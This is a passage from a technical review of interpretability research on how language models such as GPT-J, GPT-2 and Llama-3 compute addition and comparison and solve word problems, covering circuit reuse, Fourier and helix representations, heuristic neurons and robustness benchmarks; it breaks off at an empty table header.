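Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J used the later MLPs in the same way for other questions. Some questions used number words instead of digits. Others gave two quantities and asked for one of them, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 9 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" A third group asked for facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital.

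| Type of question | Later MLPs' share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic in number words | 27.8% |
| Retrieving a number | 8.7% |
| Facts | 4.2% |

The questions about Paul look like word problems and have numbers as answers, but they require no calculation. The low share therefore shows that the later MLPs do more than prepare numbers for output. It also suggests that finding a number in a story and calculating with it are largely separate steps, as they were in Exoo and colleagues' network.

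Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most important "neurons" in layer 19 for each task. Their "neurons" are the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector, whereas an MLP neuron in the usual sense can write to all of these entries at once. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words shared 50% of their top 400. Each shared 22% or 23% with number retrieval and 9% to 10% with factual recall. Two random sets of 400 would share 9.8% on average. The 50% overlap is equivalent to a Jaccard overlap of 200/600, or 0.33.

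Half is well above both chance and the figure for retrieval, so the similarity isn't only due to numbers in the answer. Some difference was inevitable because the model has to produce "seven" in one case and "7" in the other, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the calculation itself differed. The comparison also covered only one layer of one model and numbers up to 20. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has since revisited digits and number words with 13 newer models.

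### Greater-than in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a simpler operation, comparing two numbers, in a much smaller model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its predictions for the next two digits, which should be above 32. On average, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by 81.7 percentage points.

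To find the circuit, they used *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the change reaches only chosen later components. In their corrupted prompts, the war began in a year ending in 01. The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads copy the start year to the final position, and the MLPs raise the logits of later years. When the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its performance. When they swapped these inputs, the model favoured invalid years.

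The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP roughly produced the right cutoff between valid and invalid years. No single neuron could produce it alone, because a neuron's value vector is fixed while the cutoff changes with the start year.

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts, which makes this one of the earliest tests of whether a number mechanism found in one kind of sentence serves others. YY stands for the two digits that the model has to compare with:

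| Prompt | Correct answer | GPT-2's answer | Was the original circuit responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war started in 17YY and ended in 17.. | Above YY | Above YY | Yes, 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from 17YY to 17.. dollars | Above YY | Above YY | Yes, 88.9% |
| A rising list of years, then 17YY, 17.. | Above YY | Above YY | Partly, 67.8% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17.. | Above YY | YY itself | No |
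| A war ended in 17YY and started in 17.. | Below YY | Above YY | Yes, over 90% |

Adding one more MLP and two more heads to the original circuit raised the figure for the list of years to 90.3%, so the original was part of a slightly larger circuit.

The last two rows matter most for the 2021 proposal. GPT-2 had a working mechanism for "greater than" but didn't use it for a sentence that stated the comparison outright. It did use it for a war that ended in 17YY, which required the opposite comparison. This is a real example of the problem with Tom's apples, because a shortcut based on the wording led the model to reuse a mechanism in the wrong place. A researcher who knew the circuit perfectly, but not what triggers it, would have predicted both answers wrongly.

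It's also not clear that "greater than" is the right name for this mechanism. After short lists of random years, where any number could follow, GPT-2 mostly continued with a larger one, and the same circuit was responsible. "The next number is usually larger" would describe much of this behaviour equally well. Hanna and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the MLPs had memorised which years follow which. They found the start years ordered inside the network, as one might expect from a general representation of numbers. But removing the year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output only reduced the probability difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

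### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested reuse more strictly, though on two tasks without arithmetic. In the first, the model reads text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". In the second, it reads about three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one. GPT2-Medium always ranked the right name above the other in the first task. In the second, it always picked one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

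For the names, early attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. *Inhibition heads* use this to steer later heads, called *mover heads*, away from "Tom". The mover heads attend to "Anna" instead and copy that name into the output. A *negative mover head* lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The colour task uses mostly the same heads to detect repetition and copy the answer, but it relies on three *content gatherer heads* instead of inhibition heads. These pass on the object that the question is about.

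The two circuits shared 25 attention heads. Four more belonged only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Of the 18 components in GPT2-Medium's circuit for the greater-than task, only three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit.

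In the colour task, the inhibition heads attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads steer the mover heads in general, making them attend to the wrong colours should turn the mover heads away from those colours. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

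The score itself is unimpressive because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it acts directly on the logits, so this result is little evidence about the rest of the circuit. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. They raised accuracy to 81.5% on their own. As expected from the name circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

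This is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap because it tests what the shared components do. The same components can do different things in different tasks, as they did in Quirke and colleagues' mixed network. Predicting the effect of an intervention means specifying which other components will change and in which direction. If the inhibition heads had done something unrelated in the colour task, redirecting them would probably have affected the mover heads differently or not at all.

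Still, the intervention shows only that the inhibition mechanism can work in the colour task, not that the model uses it there. Without the intervention, GPT2-Medium got no benefit from the mechanism. The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL, although several heads in GPT2-XL did the same kind of job in both tasks. Larger models may have more heads available for each job. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that circuit reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

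### From counting to calendar problems

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for components that GPT-2 small reuses when it continues sequences of digits, number words and months, which all follow the same order from 1 to 12. Four attention heads were important in all three circuits, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%. One of the four detects neighbouring members of a sequence, and another promotes the next member. The MLP in layer 9 appeared to be mainly responsible for finding the next member.

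The three circuits were not interchangeable. With only the digit circuit working, GPT-2 scored 114% at continuing months, better than the intact model, but only 48% on number words. The month circuit scored 44% on digits. The circuit for the two-name task scored below zero on digits, number words and months, so the sharing seems to depend on the tasks having something in common.

Lan and colleagues then removed the 80 to 90 heads, out of 1,024, that made up each of Llama-2-7B's counting circuits. This broke 98% to 100% of the two-digit additions in their test and 92% to 96% of the subtractions. Removing 100 random heads broke 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. They take this as a sign that counting and arithmetic share circuits. That is plausible, but with so many heads removed, some may be important for reading numbers or for following the prompt at all, and the comparison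 with random heads would not reveal this. A task of similar difficulty without numbers would have been a better control.

The appendix to Lan and colleagues' paper contains the closest thing to a word problem in any of these studies. They asked Llama-2-7B questions such as "If this month is April, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" and kept 43 that it answered correctly. Removing the three most important counting heads made 37.2% of the answers (16) wrong, compared with 12.6% for three random heads. For 41 questions about dates, the figures were 24.4% and 9.2%. They call this relatively weak evidence, and the samples are small. Lan and colleagues speculate that the model turns April into 4, adds, and turns the result back into a month. If so, it would need an addition mechanism as well as counting heads, but their experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

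None of these studies compared a sum in an equation with the same sum in a story. Stolfo and colleagues named word problems as a subject for future work. Their arithmetic prompts always stated the operation, with a symbol or a word like "plus" or "sum", so the model never had to infer from a situation that it should add. No one applied to addition the kind of test that Merullo and colleagues had used, for example by copying the activations that carry the 5 and the 3 from an equation into the problem about Mia's apples and predicting the answer in advance.

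## Algorithm or collection of heuristics, 2024 to 2026

Stolfo and colleagues left open how the later MLPs of a pretrained model calculate a sum, and researchers have since proposed several answers. Some think the model applies one procedure to every pair of numbers, either by rotating them on circles or by working on each digit separately. Others think it relies on thousands of heuristics, or partial rules inside the calculation, such as "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour numbers in that range".

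### Rough size and remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". It then got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

To see how the answer developed, they converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the right one. They also measured what each MLP and attention layer added to the logits. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by some small number. For example, the MLP in layer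 33 raised the logits of even numbers.

We can describe any such pattern as a sum of waves that run along the number line. Waves with long periods barely change from one number to the next, so they can only indicate rough size. Waves with short periods indicate remainders: one with period 2 separates even from odd, and one with period 10 picks out a last digit. The strongest short waves in GPT-2-XL had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues found that five waves were enough to single out 108. The table shows how this can work, with one long wave of period 520, equal weights, and every wave at its peak at 108:

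| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 2.5 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 107 | -1 | -0.809 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 0.309 |
| 106 | 1 | 0.309 | -0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.809 |
| 113 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 4.993 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.355 | 4.355 |

The short waves easily eliminate 107, 106 and 113, but they can't separate 108 from 118 or 208. Only the long wave does that, and with equal weights it puts 108 ahead of 118 by just 0.007. A model can widen the gap by giving long waves more weight. The long wave can peak anywhere between 103 and 113, and 108 will still beat both 98 and 118. If the peak falls outside that interval, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10.

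Zhou and colleagues tested the two roles by removing either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers or both. Accuracy fell from 99.74% to the following:

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.89% | 99.12% | 5.94% |
| Short | 98.10% | 78.36% | 27.08% |

So the MLPs mainly supply the rough size of the answer, and attention contributes more to computing remainders. The errors fit this reading. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

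The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on sums from a random start, it reached only 94.44% accuracy, showed no short waves and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 53.95% from a random start, but 100% when given the pretrained model's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

Nikankin and colleagues object that the further training on sums may have shaped the mechanism. But Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training and had only four solved examples in the prompt. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's mistakes, 73% of Phi-2's, and 100% of those made by GPT-4, whose internals were not available. This is suggestive, but a model that adds column by column and misses a carry will also be off by 10.

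### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three pretrained models that had no extra training on sums. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J had an accuracy of 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They propose that these models store a number $a$ as a point on a *generalised helix*, which combines a straight line with several circles:

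$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ determines where these nine quantities appear in the residual stream. With only one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix.

To add two numbers, the model would rotate from the position of one by the angle of the other, as in the Clock algorithm. For 37 + 45 = 82, the angles are:

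| Period | 37 | 45 | Sum, without whole turns | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 295.2° |

This requires no separate carrying step, even though 7 + 5 exceeds 9. But 182 has the same four angles as 82, so the model also needs the straight line or a longer wave to tell them apart. Many of the neurons that write the answer in GPT-J promote numbers in a wave of period 200, which could serve this purpose.

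A formula can fit a model's activations without describing anything the model uses. To rule this out, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's reconstruction of the activation for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activation. The increase reached 3.09 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms, and 6.13 with the nine directions in which activations varied most. The effect disappeared when they assigned numbers to positions on the helix at random, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of numbers.

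They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a+b$ reproduced the causal effect of the last token's activation better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did.

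At the level of single neurons, they examined the *preactivation*, the value that a neuron computes before its nonlinear function. They modelled it as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

where $T$ runs over the four periods, and $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted for each neuron. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts with the rest fixed at their averages. Replacing the preactivations of these neurons with the fitted values kept roughly 75% of that performance. This is good support, though weaker than what Nanda and colleagues had for their one-layer network, where a similar replacement cost no accuracy.

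Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs get from $a$ and $b$ to $a+b$. They suspect the MLPs use the multiplication formulas of the Clock algorithm, but they observed only the inputs and the result of this step. The Pizza algorithm, or some mixture, could also produce that result from those inputs, so calling the mechanism Clock is a hypothesis about the most important step.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. It stores the two inputs on a helix, but the helix for $a+b$ explains less of what happens at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses modified algorithms. In GPT-J, they found a break at 100, which suggests a different representation for three-digit numbers. The helix also misses some of the information about a number that other tasks use. For the prompt "x - a = 0, x =", where the answer is $a$, the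 helix reproduced 68% of the real activation's effect, compared with 86% for addition. A researcher who looks for reuse of the helix may therefore find the right representation and still miss part of what the model uses.

The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries do not seem to be the cause, because the answers that were 10 too low did not come mostly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. The logits rose and fell strongly with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one scored close to it. The logits were also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why GPT-J more often answered too low.

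### Neurons as partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion by looking at what individual neurons respond to. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. In those later layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly each of them fired for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, and identified five types of heuristic:

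| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 240 to 270; raises 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | A number or the result has a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8; raises 192, 384 and 288 |
| Pattern | The digits match a template | Results with 6 in the tens place; raises 164, 464 and 63 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are equal | In subtraction, raises 0 |
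| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Their main example is 226 - 68 = 158. A neuron in layer 24 fires for results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range, but it doesn't distinguish 158 from 157 or 170. Other neurons respond to one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information to later layers. One in the first layer, for instance, fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

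The answer comes from adding up many such contributions. Suppose four neurons fire, each adding one point to every number that fits its rule:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 on division by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 138 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These rules are made-up examples, but each belongs to one of the types in the list. No single neuron has to represent the answer, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

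They classified neurons automatically. For a rule that 5,000 sums satisfy, they took the 5,000 sums on which a neuron was most active and counted how many satisfied the rule. If at least 60% did, the neuron counted as an instance of the rule. For neurons that directly promote results, they also considered how much each one raised the right answer. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one heuristic. That share is high, but the test is stricter for some rules than for others. About half of all sums have an even result, so a neuron needs only a mild preference for them to pass as a parity neuron, but it has to be far more selective to pass as a neuron for one remainder on division by 13. Naganna and colleagues still used these heuristic types as their starting point in 2026.

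Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the heuristics. When they removed all neurons of one heuristic type, defined by a particular range or remainder, accuracy on the calculations it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other calculations fell less. In a second experiment, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a given calculation and removed the neurons that matched them best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons with irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

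These results are good evidence against memorisation of individual sums. A neuron that stored "226 - 68 = 158" would fire for that calculation and few others, whereas these neurons fire for classes of calculations, including many the model probably never saw in training.

Their case against a single algorithm is weaker. They argue that a true algorithm should not make mistakes, whereas Llama-3-8B is 97% accurate on addition and 84% on multiplication. But a general procedure that runs on imprecise activations will also make mistakes. If the errors came from missing heuristics, the failed calculations should have had fewer relevant heuristics, but in a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more. The neurons raised the right answer slightly less in the incorrect cases, so the errors look more like the result of a weak signal than of missing heuristics.

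The removal experiments also don't establish that the rules are unrelated. Removing the neurons most active for 158 would damage that answer whether those neurons implemented independent rules or coordinated parts of one procedure.

Pythia-6.9B's heuristics accumulated gradually across its saved training checkpoints. Those that remained at the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics later replaced. However, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on their prompts, so these findings may not apply to a model that adds well.

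### One digit at a time

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues that models calculate each digit of the answer with a separate group of neurons. This is surprising for models such as Llama-3, which read and write 578 as a single token and so have no obvious reason to split it into digits.

To find these groups, they looked for neurons whose activation depends on the two digits in one column. For example, the sums 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both have 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to such sums, and differently to sums with other units digits, is a candidate for the units circuit. They left out sums that involve carrying.

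They then swapped activations between sums. Llama-3-8B correctly answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. When they copied only the activations of the units circuit from the second sum into the first, the answer became 573. The tens digit happens to be 7 in both answers, so this example can't show that the tens stayed put, but in the 200 pairs they used for the full test, all three digits differed. The intervention produced exactly the intended answer at these rates for addition:

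| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A random disturbance would almost never change one chosen digit to a chosen value without changing the other two, so these rates are strong evidence that the groups differ in function. But the groups are far from fully separate. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units circuit in Llama-3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31 points, other combinations of the two answers' digits gained 18, and the remaining 30 went to answers that did not combine their digits. The circuits are also large, with an average of about 60% of the neurons in each MLP of Llama-3-8B belonging to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

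Carrying seems to happen outside the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues copied this circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuit contained the carry, the answer should have been 582. On 200 such pairs, the model mostly moved towards answers like 572, with the new units digit but no carry. They therefore found circuits for the digits within a column, but not for how the columns interact.

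Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics may be fragments of these circuits. In the units circuit they found a neuron that fires for even results, and in the hundreds circuit one that fires for results from 900 to 999. Both would count as heuristics, but one would also expect this behavior from neurons that help calculate a particular digit. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as a small exploratory analysis, limited to the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit in each of ten layers.

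Models that split numbers into single digits may work differently. Gemma 2 9B writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. At the hundreds step, Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that was large for only a few layers, and no units circuit. The tens circuit may determine whether the hundreds digit receives a carry.

### Periodic structure without the function

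The wave and helix accounts both begin with the observation that models represent numbers periodically. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that this observation alone proves little. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and in word embeddings from older methods not designed for arithmetic. Even counts of how often each number appears in a body of text have the same peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers.

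They then checked whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 for even or odd and 85 for the last digit when it used embeddings from a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It scored at chance with embeddings from an *LSTM*, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

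A simple example shows how this is possible. Write each number as $10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and place it on a line at position $r + Bm$. If $B$ is 0.001, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 8 lie close to position 8, and their last digit is easy to read. If $B$ is 3, the numbers 5 and 12 both land on position 5, so the position no longer determines the last digit. But the average positions of numbers that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on are exactly as far apart as when $B$ is 0.001, so the peak at period 10 is just as high. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder in this way.

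This weakens Zhou and colleagues' evidence from models they did not alter, since that evidence consists largely of such peaks. It weakens the evidence from their GPT-2-XL experiments and for the helix much less, because in both cases researchers changed the periodic parts and the answers changed as predicted. Most modern models also pass the stricter test. Fu and colleagues report that remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 can be read almost perfectly from models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters.

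They also trained transformers on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of three, the networks developed clean circles for 2, 5 and 10. Each group of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the group to the right produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The split itself therefore forces the network to learn modular addition. With numbers below 1,000, where each number is one token, nothing does. The representations varied with the training method and the random starting point, and one network learned to generalise while another with the same training method never did. Two models can therefore have the same task and the same architecture without having the same mechanism.

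### Whether the accounts conflict

A heuristic neuron and a periodic neuron can be the same neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled a neuron's value before the nonlinear function, whereas Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation afterwards. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a+b-8)\right) - 0.9$$

and its nonlinear function turns negative values into zero. The cosine is 1 when the sum ends in 8 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron fires only for sums that end in 8. Before the nonlinear function it is a wave with period 10, and afterwards it is a pattern heuristic.

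Longer waves can become range heuristics in the same way. A wave of period 200 that peaks at 165 exceeds a cutoff of 0.89 for results between 150 and 180. It would exceed the cutoff again between 350 and 380, but subtractions using numbers up to 300 never give results that high, so a researcher would see a single range. Both teams studied GPT-J, so the two descriptions may well apply to the same neurons, though their tests covered different numbers. GPT-J also got 23% of additions right on Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, compared with 80.5% on Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

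Some heuristics don't fit this translation. Nikankin and colleagues dropped divisors that no neuron matched but kept others such as 7, 11 and 13, which implies that some neurons matched these. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't provide remainders for these divisors, and Fu and colleagues' classifier did no better than chance at reading remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9 from embeddings. The neuron for results divisible by 8 doesn't fit easily either. The helix is at best part of the mechanism if such neurons contribute much to the model's accuracy, but they may be incidental if there are only a few. Settling this requires measuring their contribution to accuracy, which can't be learned from a count of heuristic types.

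The digit-by-digit account also overlaps with the others, since a wave of period 10 carries the last digit, but it can make different predictions. In the carry experiment, for example, the units digit of 578 changed to 2. If the rest of the model only estimated that the answer was near 578, the best candidate would be 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. If the tens circuit had fixed the 7 separately, the answer would be 572. Baeumel and colleagues' results favour 572, but they are averages over many sums, including some where the two accounts predict the same answer. A better test would separate out the sums where the predictions differ.

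### What would count as an algorithm

Finding partial rules inside a model doesn't settle whether it has an algorithm. People who add on paper also rely on memorised facts such as 7 + 5 = 12, and we still say that they follow a general method, because they apply the same facts in every column. An algorithm differs from a collection of unrelated heuristics mainly in how its parts fit together. Its rules cover all cases systematically, and they work for the same reason on every pair of numbers. When the heuristics are unrelated, success on one pair is little evidence of success on another.

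One way to test whether a model uses an algorithm or a collection of heuristics is to replace the neurons with a short formula and measure how much accuracy remains. In GPT-J, roughly 75% of it did, which is more than a collection of unrelated rules would account for, though the formula is not a complete explanation.

The most informative test is to try numbers outside the range in which researchers found the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark covered numbers up to 99, Zhou and colleagues up to 260, and Nikankin and colleagues up to 300. Baeumel and colleagues went up to 999, but only with three-digit answers. Within these ranges, a few thousand heuristics can imitate a general procedure very well.

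Longer numbers distinguish a general procedure from heuristics tied to short sums. Llama-3 splits each number in 412347 + 205231 into groups of three digits, so the last groups form the earlier short sum, 347 + 231. If the model has a general procedure, the neurons that produce 578 in the short sum should also produce it here, and swapping the units circuit should again change it to 573. If the model has heuristics tied to short sums, it would need new ones for the longer sum, and its accuracy should depend heavily on which sums are common in the training data.

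A model that gets long sums wrong may still be using an algorithm. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network followed a precise formula and still failed on long carries. The pattern of errors is more informative, because errors concentrated at long carries suggest a general procedure with limited reach, whereas a concentration at rare numbers suggests a patchwork of heuristics.

Finding that a model uses its addition mechanism in word problems, as the 2021 proposal hoped to, would be evidence against shortcuts based on the wording. The mechanism could still be a collection of heuristics, because a model that adds with partial rules would use the same rules, with the same gaps, in word problems. Only evidence about the mechanism itself can rule this out, and that evidence is still mixed for Llama-3, the model family used in much of the later work on reuse.

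What would count as reuse also depends on the account. Under the heuristics account, it would mean finding the same few hundred neurons per layer in both equations and stories. Under the digit-by-digit account, the relevant groups cover more than half of each layer, so even unrelated tasks would share many neurons. If the helix is what matters, two tasks could both produce a helix for $a+b$ with different neurons, and comparing neurons would miss what the tasks have in common.

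## How a word problem becomes a sum, 2025

A prompt such as "5 + 3 =" gives both the numbers and the operation, so the accounts of addition in pretrained models could start with the calculation. In a word problem, the model first has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them. It might represent the situation in the story, or it might guess from wording such as "more".

### Shortcuts taken from the wording

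In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021), Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal showed that the best programs for solving word problems at the time relied heavily on such guesses. Programs that saw only the story, without the question at the end, still solved a large fraction of the problems, even though the question is usually needed to know what to calculate. Programs that ignored word order also did surprisingly well.

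Patel and colleagues then varied existing problems to create a harder set called SVAMP, on which the best programs scored substantially lower. In one SVAMP problem, Paco has 26 salty and 17 sweet cookies, eats 9 salty and 14 sweet ones, and the question is how many salty cookies are left. The answer is 26 - 9 = 17, and the other two numbers are irrelevant. (17 also happens to be the original number of sweet cookies, so a program could get this one right by copying.)

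Mirzadeh and colleagues made a similar argument about large language models in 2024 with a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of multi-step school word problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions. When they also added an irrelevant clause, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

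The evidence from changed names and numbers now looks weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8, even before correcting for the number of models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only 4 of the 8 changes remained significant. Microsoft's phi-2, for example, did worse on the new versions when it had to calculate the answers itself, but not when it wrote Python code to calculate them, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic rather than with setting up the problem. However, some of the nonsignificant changes may still be real, because moderate declines are hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

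Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, and here the evidence of a weakness is much stronger. Suppose Mia has 5 apples and picks 3 more, and 2 of the apples are smaller than the rest. A model that subtracts the small apples will answer 6 instead of 8. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, added clauses of this kind to GSM-Symbolic problems. For comparison, they also added neutral clauses, some with the same numbers and some without any. The models could write out their reasoning:

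| Clause added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting, with a number | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Making a word problem longer barely lowers a model's accuracy. Adding an unneeded number lowers it somewhat, and much more when its clause makes it look relevant. We would expect this if models tend to use every number that seems to belong in the calculation.

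*MSCR* (2025) reports that replacing a single word also significantly reduced the accuracy of nearly all of the twelve models tested. But an automated attack generated these replacements to cause errors, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary rewording would cause them. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma 2 9B both date from 2024, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, which may handle altered problems much better.

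### Setting up a sum and calculating it

A wrong answer to a word problem can come from the wrong expression or from a mistake in working it out. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two skills separately. "CoT" in their title stands for *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. They gave seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, four versions of each problem. For example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes:

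| Task | What the model reads | Correct output | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
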